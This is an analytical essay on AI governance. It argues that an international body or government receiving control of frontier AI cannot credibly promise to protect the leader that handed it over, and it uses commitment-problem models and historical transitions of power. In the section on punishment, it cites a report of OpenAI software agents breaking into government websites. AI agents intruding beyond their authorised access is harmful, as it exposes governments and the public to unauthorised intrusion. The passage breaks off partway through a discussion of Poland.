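# Why a body receiving control of advanced AI cannot credibly promise to protect the actor that handed it over

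## What would a leader in AI give up by handing over control, and what could it lose?

Proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes ask the leader in AI to place its most capable systems under someone else's control. The new controller might be an international agency, a coalition of states or, where a company is ahead, that company's own government. In return, the leader would get promises about how the new controller will treat it. But the transfer takes away much of what the leader could have used to enforce those promises. Scholars of international relations call this pattern a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it.

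Suppose a state's companies build AI models about seven months ahead of anyone else's. Other governments fear accidents and what the state might do with its lead, so they propose a treaty. The state would give an international body the weights of its best models (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). It would also put its largest data centres under the body's management and stop training new models outside it. In return, the state would get 30 per cent of the body's revenue, an amnesty for whatever its laboratories did while developing AI, guaranteed access for its own firms and armed forces, and a fifth of the votes on the governing council. The state signs and hands over the weights and data centres, but two years later a majority on the council wants different terms.

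The *leader* is the state or company that holds the most advanced AI and that others ask to give up control of it. The *recipient* is the body, coalition or government that receives control. A *handover* transfers control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, from leader to recipient. It can cover the models, the computing power, or the right to build and deploy AI.

The leader could get some of these parts back more easily than others. Once the recipient has the weights it can copy them, and no later vote would delete the copies. The leader could send police to retake data centres that are still on its own soil, and it could start building again without permission if it still had the chips and the engineers. It could not recover the lost time, and most of what it gives up is its chance to build the next system first. A model that is seven months ahead today will be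 ordinary in seven months if others keep working. A leader that took everything back after two years would therefore have an old model and researchers who were out of practice, while the recipient had moved on.

### Who hands over to whom

When a state hands control of advanced AI to an international body, no court with a police force has authority over both. But the state keeps its territory, army and tax revenue, which may matter a good deal if the body breaks its promise.

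A company that hands control of its AI to its own government can appeal to the courts, but the government writes the laws those courts apply. After the deal, the government can change the law or invoke national security, and the company has to hope that judges and voters will object.

A company may also hand over control to a rival, or to a consortium of firms that pool their work. Both sides are then subject to the same state, or at least to states that enforce contracts, so the company can sue if the recipient breaks its promise. But the right to sue protects the company only while court damages still matter to a recipient whose AI is far stronger than anyone else's.

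### Three ways it could go wrong for the leader

*Redistribution* means that the recipient taxes or shares out the leader's gains beyond the agreed terms. In the story above, the council cuts the leader's portion of the revenue from 30 per cent to 10. It may do so in good faith. If AI brings in a hundred times what the negotiators expected, 30 per cent for one country will look absurd to the other members, and they may be right. The pressure to rewrite the clause that sets the leader's share therefore grows as that share becomes more valuable.

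*Punishment* means that the recipient holds the leader to account for past conduct. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* recounts how software agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. A body with Australia among its members might want to pursue that. A body in which China votes might want redress for American limits on chip exports, which the US Commerce Department tightened again in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Some of these claims might well be just, but a leader could still dread them, and the amnesty in its treaty lasts only as long as the council chooses to respect it.

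*Exclusion* means losing access to the systems or a say over them. The council might decide that its newest models are too dangerous for any army, then make exceptions for some members but not for the leader. Or it might admit thirty new members, reducing the leader's fifth of the votes to a tiny share. For a state, this is probably the most serious of the three harms, because a leader that has stopped building AI systems has no other source of them. It also makes the other two harms easier to inflict, since a leader without votes can do little to protect its revenue or its amnesty.

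### The ordinary commitment problem and its reverse

Discussions of trust and AI usually treat the leader as the party whose promises nobody believes. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Those adversaries may fear a "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority so great that its holder could get its way in every domain and go on doing so. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible. But a rival that believes it is possible might attack before the United States gets there, even at some risk of nuclear war. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to reassure its adversaries.

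A US promise to respect other countries' sovereignty fails to reassure rivals because the United States may have little reason to keep it after gaining the advantage in AI. Breaking the promise today would damage a reputation the country values. Some years later, the gains from breaking it could be enormous and the penalties smaller. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, particularly if the country profited. Foreign governments can punish the United States only through later dealings, which an all-powerful United States may not need. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem: penalties that deter promise-breaking now may be too small once the promiser is much stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the officials who made the promise may change their aims or lose office to people who never shared them. A rival that foresees these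 problems will trust the promise less from the start.

A handover looks like the way out. If the rivals cannot trust the leader with the advantage, let the leader give it to a body on which they all sit. The advantage still exists, though, and somebody still holds it. Now the leader has to wonder what the holder will do in a few years' time, when the gains from breaking the treaty are large and the leader has little left to threaten with. This is the *reverse commitment problem*: the recipient cannot bind itself to protect a leader that has given up its advantage. (What exactly would make its promise credible is a matter of comparing what it gains by breaking the promise with what it then loses.)

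A leader that hands over control of AI has fewer grounds for reassurance than its rivals would have if it kept control. Patell and Guest find some room for reassuring rivals, mostly because of uncertainty. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would want to use one to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up. Any of these doubts reduces the proof they need before deciding against war. The leader can still doubt that AI will confer a decisive advantage, which would give it less reason to fear the recipient. But it cannot doubt who would have the advantage, since the purpose of the handover is to give it to the recipient, and it cannot expect to catch up if the treaty forbids it to build advanced AI. It is left guessing at the recipient's intentions, which are hard to predict if the recipient is a council that includes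 the leader's rivals.

However, a leader that disbelieves the recipient's promise can refuse to hand over control, whereas a rival that disbelieves an American promise has to live with the danger, race to catch up, or attack. If the reverse problem goes unsolved, the more likely result is therefore no deal. Everyone then still faces the ordinary problem, which may lead to war if it goes unsolved.

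The leader risks much less under an agreement that lets it keep its AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty in which the NATO states and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so a signatory's main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to its reputation. Enforcement is weak, but the leader keeps its laboratories and chips and can leave. Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based partly on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so that signatories would have time to respond if a non-signatory began to catch up. If a handover treaty had the same clause, the leader could withdraw, but the recipient would still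 hold most of what made withdrawal worthwhile.

### Leads and talks in late 2026

Finke also expects the incentives of states that enter such a treaty to depend sensitively on how far the leading state is ahead of the next one, and assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the same average lead. On its index of model capabilities, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months.

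Most of the more recent estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's own test results had suggested two months, but the larger figure seems more reliable because some of CAISI's tests are not public, and a developer cannot tune a model to a test it has never seen. CAISI also found GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of about six months. The lowest figure in circulation is three to six months, in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The highest is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, which projects that the gap will grow to as much as nine months. It gives two reasons: Washington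 has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies have made it harder to train other models on their models' output, a practice known as distillation.

These figures all describe publicly available models, but a recipient would also get the unreleased ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* accepts a gap of six to seven months in released models and adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months. The added two months are a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check. The article puts the gap at 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American work at all, so followers already recover about half of the lead without anyone's consent. A recipient that passed the leader's models on to all its members would eliminate the rest at once.

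There is no accepted answer to how many months of lead would make an American government feel secure. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, put the question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none of them had a clear figure. This makes a handover treaty harder to draft, because a leader that cannot say how much of its lead it needs will struggle to say what compensation or protection would make up for losing it.

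Existing agreements fall far short of a handover. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. They hire the auditors themselves and do not hand over their models or chips.

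The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, and the White House said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, and would set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Both sides promised further cooperation, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major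 breakthrough. The American side showed no interest in a common controller. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, Veja reported, and Bessent said on his return that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne.

Neither the accord nor the dialogue transfers a model, a data centre or the right to build from a leader to a recipient, and no such transfer of frontier AI seems to have happened anywhere else. The closest case in 2026 was inside the United States. In June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, should reach the public, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anthropic still had its weights and computers, but the decision to deploy no longer seems to have been the company's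 alone.

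## Why is the new controller's promise not enough?

Economists have studied a version of the reverse commitment problem by asking why a ruler who keeps his country poor does not sell his power. Citizens who expect him to take whatever they earn have little reason to earn much, so even a large share of their income brings him little. If he stepped down, they would work and invest more. They could use the extra income to pay him a pension larger than what he collects now and still be better off.

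### The double commitment problem

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that such bargains fail because no one can enforce them. The Coase theorem holds that people who can cheaply write enforceable contracts will bargain their way to the most valuable outcome, regardless of who owns what at the start. If this held in politics, powerful groups would choose the policies that make their country richest and then take a share of the gains. But private contracts hold because the state enforces them. When the state, or the group that controls it, is one of the parties, no one can force it to keep its side of the bargain.

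Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem. Rulers who keep their power cannot bind themselves not to use it. If they give it up, the citizens cannot bind themselves to keep paying them, because the former rulers can no longer enforce the promise. In the case of AI, rivals distrust the leader for the first reason, and the leader distrusts the recipient for the second.

Acemoglu's model has one ruler and many citizens. The citizens can produce for the market, where the ruler can take everything, or in a less productive way that he cannot tax. They expect him to take everything, so they stay out of the market, and his only income comes from the country's natural resources. Everyone would be better off if he stepped down and the citizens paid him slightly more than that income every year. If the citizens can bind themselves to pay, he accepts and the economy reaches its full output. The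 economy also reaches full output if the ruler stays and can bind himself to a moderate tax. If neither side can bind itself, and each decides without regard to what the other did in the past, the country stays poor.

A binding promise from either side would therefore be enough. If a leader in AI could prove that it would never abuse its advantage, its rivals would have much less need for a handover. The leader would also have much less reason to refuse a handover if the recipient could prove that it would protect the leader.

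### What changes when promises bind

Acemoglu shared the 2024 economics Nobel with Simon Johnson and James Robinson, partly for work on this problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) contains a simplified model of it. A small elite starts out in power, and the masses are the majority. Everyone owns the same asset and can invest it in a formal sector or in a less productive informal one. The elite first decides whether to grant democracy. The masses then decide whether to revolt, everyone invests, and whoever holds power sets the taxes. The elite can tax all of the masses' formal income but only part of their informal income.

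In a hypothetical village of 100 people, 20 belong to the elite. Each person's asset earns 10 in the formal sector or 6 in the informal one, and the elite can tax half of informal income.

The model is easiest to solve from the end. Once people have invested, an elite in power has no reason to set the tax below the maximum. The masses foresee this and put everything into the informal sector, where each of them earns 6 and keeps 3. Each member of the elite earns 10 and also gets 12 from taxing the masses. Under democracy the masses set the tax to zero, everyone invests in the formal sector, and everyone gets 10. The village as a whole is then much richer, but each member of the elite gets 10 instead of 22.

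| | Elite (20 people) | Masses (80 people) | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite keeps power | 440 | 240 | 680 |
| Elite gives up power, no payment | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Elite gives up power, binding payment of 400 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Now suppose that the two groups can make a binding agreement on taxes and payments before anyone invests. The change creates 320 of new income. If they split it equally, each group ends up 160 better off than before, which requires the masses to pay the elite 400. A footnote in the Academy's paper notes that, as long as the masses make such a payment, both groups do equally well whether the elite steps down or keeps power and agrees to a tax of zero.

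Without binding promises, the masses would not make the payment. Once the elite has stepped down, the masses can keep the 400 by doing nothing, and each of them cares only about his or her own income. The elite foresees this and stays in power.

The elite gives up power without compensation if the masses can credibly threaten to revolt. In the model, a revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. If it destroyed half, everyone would be left with 5. That is more than the 3 that the masses keep under elite rule, so they would revolt. The elite would rather have 10 under democracy than 5 after a revolt, so it gives up power. It has to do this to make redistribution credible, because the masses know that if it only promised lower taxes, it would raise them again as soon as the masses had invested.

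The elite in this model therefore hands over power without protection, but only when keeping power has become dangerous. A leader in AI may be in the same position if it expects its rivals to attack.

### Bargains that fail when power shifts

No ordinary courts or police enforce promises between states. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that, under very broad conditions, two rational states on the brink of war have some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, because fighting is destructive. They may fail to reach it because each side bluffs about its strength, or because they "cannot trust each other to uphold the deal".

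This lack of trust does not require bad character or poor information. Fearon assumes that the states understand each other's motives perfectly and that these motives never change. He compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may fight anyway, even though each knows what the other wants. Similarly, getting to know the recipient better will not necessarily help a leader in AI. The leader could read every memo the council's delegates ever wrote and correctly conclude that they would break the treaty once doing so benefited them.

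*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains when such bargains break down. What a state can get by negotiating depends on what it could get by fighting. If power is about to shift sharply, the rising side cannot credibly promise to settle later for less than its new strength will bring. The declining side may then prefer to fight while it still can. Powell found the same mechanism in models of preventive war, long civil wars, and the coups and transitions to democracy that Acemoglu and Robinson studied.

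One of his cases is especially close to a handover. States sometimes bargain over things that confer power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A concession then strengthens the adversary, which demands more. Control of frontier AI probably confers power in the same way, so the leader would be giving up the asset it needs to enforce the new controller's promise. But unlike a state whose neighbour is growing faster, the leader can prevent the shift in power by declining to sign.

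Powell's basic bargaining model also gives a way to estimate what a former leader could still secure by force. If a state would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of what the two sides are fighting over, the state can expect to get a share of *p*(1 − *d*) by fighting. A former leader with a 37.5 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of the total could expect 0.375 × 0.8, or 30 per cent of the original total.

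If both sides know these numbers, the stronger side does best to offer exactly 30 per cent. The weaker side gains nothing by refusing, and the stronger side avoids the losses of a war. A recipient that broke its promise would therefore probably not have to fight the former leader. It could cut the leader's share to 30 per cent, and the leader would accept.

### How large a promise can be

Suppose the world is worth 80 in total without a handover, with 60 going to the leader and 20 to the others. The units stand for whatever the parties value, such as income, safety or influence. With a handover the world would be worth 100, because the race for AI would be over and accidents would be rarer. Any division that gives the leader more than 60 and the others more than 20 would leave everyone better off.

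The recipient, which acts for the others, promises the leader 70. The leader's *residual power*, meaning what it can still secure for itself after the handover without the recipient's goodwill, is worth 30. The recipient gets 30 if it keeps its promise and 70 if it breaks it without penalty. The leader expects to end up with 30, which is less than the 60 it has now, so it refuses. The total stays at 80 instead of rising to 100.

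The recipient is also worse off because it can break its promise. It ends up with 20, but it would have had 30 if it had been able to make the promise binding.

A penalty for breaking the promise changes the result. Call the leader's residual power *r*, the promise *x*, and the recipient's cost of breaking its word *c*. The cost might consist of sanctions, lost cooperation or unrest among the recipient's own members. If the recipient keeps its promise, it gets 100 − *x*. If it breaks it, it gets 100 − *r* − *c*. It will keep the promise as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means that

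*x* ≤ *r* + *c*.

The most the recipient can credibly promise is therefore the leader's residual power plus what the recipient would lose by breaking its word. The leader will not accept less than 60 and can secure 30 by itself, so that loss has to be at least 30. For the original promise of 70 to be credible, the loss would have to be 40. Similarly, Patell and Guest conclude that an American promise of restraint is credible only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive United States would gain from using its advantage.

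Writing a more generous number into the treaty does not help. If the recipient would lose only 10 by breaking its word, the leader can expect at most 40, whether the treaty specifies 70 or 90. A recipient that would lose 35 would do better to promise 65 than 70, because the leader could believe the smaller figure.

The rule also doesn't depend on the size of the benefits. If a handover made the world worth 200, the recipient could offer the leader far more, but the largest credible promise would still be *r* + *c*. A leader with a fixed residual power of 30 would therefore still refuse unless the cost of breaking the promise rose too. But if the leader could always secure 30 per cent of the total, as in the war example, its residual power would rise to 60 and it would lose nothing by agreeing. Whether residual power is a fixed amount or a share of the total may therefore matter more to the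 leader than how beneficial the handover is, although people who urge a leader to give up control usually talk about the benefits.

The recipient could try to avoid the problem by paying in advance. But before the handover the others have only 20 between them. If they paid all of it to the leader on the day of signing, the leader would end up with 50, which is still less than 60. The rest has to come out of what the handover creates, and by then the recipient controls that. (It might be able to borrow the missing 10, if it found lenders who trusted it more than the leader does.)

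### Repeated dealing

People often keep promises that no court would enforce, because they expect to deal with each other again. In Acemoglu's model, a ruler can keep his promises for the same reason. If he takes everything this year, the citizens will leave the market, and from next year his only income will be from natural resources. A patient ruler may therefore prefer a moderate tax every year to one big seizure.

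The same logic can give a recipient a reason to keep its promise. Suppose the recipient makes the smallest promise that the leader would accept, which is 60. Breaking it gains the recipient 30 once, but the leader then stops cooperating, and the recipient loses 10 in every later year. The recipient's choice depends on its discount factor, *β*, the weight that it puts on next year compared with this year. The future losses are worth 10*β* + 10*β*² + 10*β*³ + … = 10*β*/(1 − *β*), which is at least 30 when *β* is at least 0.75.

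That requirement is not very demanding, since a government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year has a discount factor of about 0.95. But the result depends on how much the recipient needs the former leader. If the leader's cooperation is worth only 2 a year, the recipient must have a discount factor of at least about 0.94, which the same government barely meets. It would fall short if there were even a small chance each year that it would stop needing the former leader.

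The example also assumes that the cooperation keeps its value. If it were instead worth 10 in the first year, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third, and so on, the total would never exceed 20, and the recipient would take the 30 however patient it was. This seems a fairly realistic worry with AI, because most of what a former leader has to offer, such as its engineers' experience and knowledge of how its models work, goes out of date.

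Another assumption is that the recipient gains only once from breaking its promise. That may be true if it seizes a stock of chips or cancels an amnesty, but if it cuts the leader's share of the revenue, it gains every year. A recipient that gains 30 every year and loses cooperation worth 10 every year from the second onwards will break its promise however patient it is. The leader's cooperation would have to be worth 40 a year for the threshold to return to 0.75.

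Acemoglu works out the repeated game only for the ruler's promise to the citizens. Citizens can punish a ruler by withholding next year's market output. A ruler who has stepped down has no further move in the model, so he cannot punish citizens who stop his pension. Repetition therefore supports a ruler's promise to citizens better than it supports their promise to a former ruler. It helps a former leader only if the leader keeps something the recipient will want again, perhaps the factories that make its chips or the land and electricity for its data centres.

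The recipient might also keep its promise to the first state to encourage a second state to hand over its AI. But Fearon notes that states can build a reputation for this only if they expect to deal with each other often enough in similar enough situations. A handover of the world's most advanced AI may happen only once. Breaking the promise could still damage the recipient's reputation in other areas, such as trade or arms control, but a recipient with by far the best AI might not care much.

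### Promises that weaken over time

The leader has to judge the promise by what will support it when the recipient is tempted to break it, which may be years after signing. Suppose that at signing the leader's residual power is 30 and the recipient would lose 40 by breaking its word, so the promise of 70 is credible. Three years later, AI has helped the recipient's economy grow enormously, and sanctions that would have cost it 40 would now cost it only 15. The former leader has not trained a model since signing and could secure only 20 by itself, so the largest credible promise has fallen to 35.

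The power shift problem also applies to the recipient. Patell and Guest point out that sums that look very large today might seem trivial after massive economic growth. A treaty fine, for example, would have to grow with the recipient's wealth to keep deterring it. Even then, the leader should judge the promise by the moment when deterrence is weakest, because the recipient needs only one good opportunity to break it.

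In Acemoglu's model, the ruler's temptation to seize everything grows with the amount there is to seize. If he is only moderately patient, he can credibly promise to leave a smaller economy alone but not a larger one. The promises in a treaty on AI might likewise become less credible as the amount to be seized grows.

The type shift problem applies to the recipient too, since a later council may hate the leader or see the penalties differently. In Patell and Guest's model of this risk, a rival of the United States refrains from a preventive attack only if the probability that a restrained United States turns aggressive is no greater than the cost of war divided by the harm an aggressive United States would do.

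A leader who gets 70 if the recipient keeps its promise and 30 otherwise can expect 70 − 40*q*, where *q* is the probability that the promise is broken. This is at least 60 only if *q* is no more than a quarter. If the promise were 61, the leader could accept a probability of only about 3 per cent. A more generous promise therefore lets the leader accept a greater risk that the wrong people come to power, but it also gives the recipient more to gain by breaking it, so it needs a higher penalty to be credible.

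Small risks also add up. If a hostile majority has a 3 per cent chance each year of taking over the council and breaking the treaty, the chance over ten years is about 26 per cent. That risk would already be too high for a leader promised 70, if it cared only about its position at the end of the ten years.

Turnover weakens the promise even when successors have the same aims. The ruler in Acemoglu's model may lose office to a rival at the end of each year. The more likely this is, the less he values future income and the more tempted he is to take everything now. Suppose the recipient's officials care only about what happens while they are in office and have a 10 per cent chance of losing office each year. In the example with a gain of 30 and a yearly loss of 10, the discount factor they need to keep the promise rises from 0.75 to about 0.83.

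The leader will learn little from how the recipient behaves during the negotiations. Patell and Guest show that spending money up front to prove good intentions fails as a signal when the prize is great enough. An actor that plans to exploit its advantage later has even more to gain from looking harmless than an honest one does, so it will spend the money too. Speeches, visits and a friendly first year probably fail as signals for the same reason.

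### A nuclear power and a company

A state with nuclear weapons would keep a good deal of power after a handover. An advantage in AI would be decisive only if its holder could reduce the expected damage from a nuclear counterattack to a level it could bear, and Patell and Guest say that this would require meeting a series of demanding technical conditions. If such a state could secure 55 of its 60 by itself, the recipient would have to lose only 5 by breaking its promise, so modest penalties might be enough.

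However, nuclear weapons protect some things better than others. The state could credibly threaten to use them against an invasion, but not over a cut in its share of the revenue from 30 per cent to 10, since everyone would know that it would not start a nuclear war over money. Exclusion from the newest systems falls in between. A state shut out of them may not be in danger this year, but it may have good reason to fear that the recipient will one day be able to disable its weapons. Its residual power is therefore large for survival but small for income and influence. How far this reassures the leader depends on how much of its 60 comes from security rather than the wish to stay ahead.

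A company that hands over its AI to its own government has no army and no territory. It can threaten that its engineers will resign, or it can sue and hope the government obeys the ruling. If these options were worth 5 and the company had 60 to lose, the government would have to lose 55 by breaking its promise for the promise to be enough.

But a company probably could not count on keeping 60 by refusing a handover, because its government can regulate or nationalise it anyway. If refusal would leave it with 20, a cost of 15 would be enough. A company may therefore accept a weak promise because it has little choice. Governments also deal with companies all the time, so one that cheated an AI developer might find other firms less willing to invest. An international body would have less reason to protect its reputation after its first and only handover.

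### Which assumptions matter most

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that no one can force the recipient to keep its word. If a court or an outside power could do so, the cost *c* would rise, possibly enough to solve the problem. Votes on the council, a handover in stages and guarantees from third parties are all attempts to raise *c* or to preserve *r*.

The example also treats the recipient as a single actor that wants as large a share as possible. A real council would have many members, and some of them might lose if it cheated, for instance because they sell to the former leader or fear that they will be next. People also care about more than their own share. Officials may keep a promise because they think it wrong to break it, and a council that AI had made immensely rich might not bother to fight over a larger share. Patell and Guest doubt that a recipient would ever have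 no such reasons to keep its promise. But wealth does not end competition over military security or votes, which one state can gain only if another loses some, so a rich recipient might honour the revenue clause and still shut the leader out.

The assumption that the leader gets 60 by refusing is perhaps the weakest. Suppose refusal might provoke an attack, and a war would leave the leader with 10. If the leader thought the chance of war was 60 per cent or more, it would do at least as well to hand over its AI and keep its residual power of 30. The same is true if it thinks a continuing race will probably end in a disaster with its own systems. Like the elite that fears a revolt, such a leader might agree to a handover without any guarantee, even though it would still expect the recipient to break its promise.

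Finally, both sides may be wrong about how much power the leader will keep after the handover, and the leader has reasons to mislead the recipient about it. It gains by appearing weak during the negotiations, because a weak leader can ask for stronger guarantees, and by appearing strong afterward, because the recipient will then be more careful. If the recipient believed the leader was weak and took too much, the former leader might decide to fight after all.

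## What happened to rulers and states that gave up power in return for promises?

Many rulers have stepped down in return for promises of safety, and a few states have given up weapons in return for assurances from stronger ones. An actor that hands over control of advanced AI would be in roughly the position of an outgoing ruler, and the body that receives it would be in the position of the new government. The comparison is loose because a new government takes over courts, an army and a civil service in which the old ruler may still have friends, while an international body in charge of AI would start with none of these. But these cases are the nearest thing to evidence on how long such promises last and why they are kept.

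### Rulers who wrote the next constitution

An outgoing elite can try to protect itself by writing the constitution its successors will govern under. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) stress that political institutions regulate who will hold power in future as well as who benefits today, so a ruler who shapes them gets more durable protection than a promise.

In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) tested whether a constitution written by the outgoing regime protects its ruler. They studied 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004, recording what happened to the last ruler before each one during his first year out of office. In the 54 cases where the new democracy kept a constitution written by the old regime, five rulers (about 9 per cent) suffered exile, prison or death. In the other 59, where it wrote its own constitution or went back to an earlier democratic one,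 14 did (about 24 per cent).

Two more punishments among the 54 would have made the gap hard to tell from chance. But it remains when Albertus and Menaldo control for the ruler's age and time in office, the country's income, civil war and foreign conflicts. Depending on the controls, an inherited constitution lowers the risk of punishment by about 15 to 19 percentage points.

A ruler strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to escape punishment without one. Albertus and Menaldo try to separate the effect of the constitution from that of the ruler's strength with instrumental variables, which must affect whether the constitution survives but have no other influence on the ruler's fate. They use the age of the country's state institutions and whether the old regime had a legislature with real power over the executive. Either could help a ruler in other ways, since an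 old and capable state may also be better at protecting its former head. Their linear estimates run from about 0.9 to 1.4 on a scale where 1 would move a ruler from certain punishment to certain safety. These are too large to take literally, and Albertus and Menaldo themselves caution against reading them as probabilities. Individual cases support their argument a little. Ferdinand Marcos, a powerful ruler of the Philippines, left no constitution behind and ended up in exile, while B. J. Habibie, a weak president of Indonesia, left one and was safe.

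Tanaka argues in *Retirement Planning for Dictators* that autocrats who hold competitive elections fare better after office, which might explain part of the gap if the same rulers tend to do both. Albertus and Menaldo also find that rulers with highly personal regimes did worse than those backed by an army or a ruling party. An army or a party can keep defending a ruler after he leaves office.

These data follow leaders for only one year after they leave office, so they can miss later prosecutions. South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan counts as safe because nothing happened to him in the year after he left office in 1988. Eight years later a court sentenced him to death for mutiny, insurrection and bribery, although the state commuted the sentence in 1997 and he went free. Chile's Augusto Pinochet also counts as safe. His constitution gave members of the old regime seats in the senate for life, let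 the armed forces choose their own chief, and tilted elections towards his allies. The Chilean opposition largely respected it. But in October 1998 British police arrested Pinochet in London at the request of a judge in Spain, which had made him no promise, and he spent more than 16 months in detention. A former leader in AI would have the same problem with any state that stayed out of the treaty.

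The effect on redistribution is easier to measure. Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* covers public budgets in up to 151 countries, in some cases from 1950 to 2006. It compares each country with itself over time and adjusts for worldwide changes from year to year. Democracies that inherited a constitution had governments 1.78 percentage points of GDP smaller than those that wrote their own. They spent 0.51 points less on education, health and housing, and collected 0.58 points less in taxes on incomes, profits and capital gains. Each difference is 8 to 10 per cent of the sample average. So the old elite's constitution seems to have reduced redistribution moderately. Social spending under these constitutions was about the same as it had been under dictatorship, which suggests that the elite did not lose much from the change to democracy.

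Elites that were stronger when they left power could get more. Using panel data for 1972 to 2008, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found that democracy increased redistribution only where the old elite was politically weak during the transition, for instance because it faced a revolution. This fits the rule *x* ≤ *r* + *c*, since a weak elite has little residual power.

An elected majority has several reasons to obey a constitution that its opponents wrote. Overturning one takes a broad coalition, which is hard to assemble. If the government ignores the clauses it dislikes, others can more easily ignore the clauses it needs. A written constitution also helps the army and the old elite act together against the government, because everyone can see when the government has violated it. In Albertus and Menaldo's data, democracies with inherited constitutions also had armies about a third larger, and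 right-wing parties were 15 per cent more likely to hold the executive. In Bulgaria, the former communists used their 44 per cent of the seats in parliament to get corruption charges against a former leader dropped.

These arrangements tend not to last. The book records 80 periods of democracy under a constitution inherited from dictatorship, in 49 countries between 1800 and 2006. In 50 of them the democracy changed the constitution, and in eight it fell back into dictatorship without having done so. The rate of constitutional change rose by 156 per cent after the former dictator died. The death of caretaker leaders, who had held office for less than a year to organise elections, made no detectable difference, which suggests that the effect isn't simply due to time passing. An economic slump also sped up change, but only when the dictator was already dead. While he lived, his allies could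 rally around him and had strong reasons to fear prosecution, whereas their successors had less at stake. Chile, however, removed the most protective parts of Pinochet's constitution while he was still alive, in 2005, 15 years after he left the presidency.

A state that gave up its AI would outlast the officials and engineers who remembered the deal and had the most to lose if it collapsed. The protection would probably weaken as they retired.

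Keeping some power after giving up control can also be dangerous. In a model by Debs (2010), a new government may kill an ousted dictator because he cannot credibly promise not to use his capacity for violence later, and the greater that capacity, the more likely he is to die once he loses office. A former leader in AI that kept a secret laboratory as insurance might provoke the same reaction. The laboratory would make it better able to fight, but would also give the body that received control more reason to act against it early.

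Myanmar's generals got around this problem by openly keeping some of their power. Fearon and Francois's *Elite-Initiated Democratization* describes how the 2008 constitution left the army in charge of three key ministries and the staffing of local administration, and gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any amendment. Aung San Suu Kyi's party won the 2015 election and could pass laws, but it could not carry them out in the army's areas. To change this, the party would have had to start a fight it would probably lose. The generals suffered none of the three harms. But in February 2021, after the party had won again by a landslide, they arrested Suu Kyi and took back the rest of the state. A recipient that knew this history might refuse any guarantee that let the former leader reverse the handover at will.

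### Poland: a promise that protected its makers

Albertus and Menaldo's article treats Poland as a country that did not inherit its constitution, but their book lists a communist constitution that Poland inherited and annulled in 1992. Either way, the constitution probably protected Polish communists less than the contents of their own police files did.

At the Round Table talks of early 1989, Poland's communist government agreed to partly free elections, and the trade union Solidarity and its allies accepted that 65 per cent of the seats in the lower house would go to the communists and their partner parties. The two sides also had an understanding that the opposition would not pursue members of the old regime or expose those who had secretly worked for it. In June Solidarity won almost every seat it was allowed to contest. The communists' partner parties then changed sides, and by September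 Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity, Tadeusz Mazowiecki. His government did not open the secret police files, although doing so would have been popular with many voters and would have damaged the communists, who had lost their guaranteed majority.

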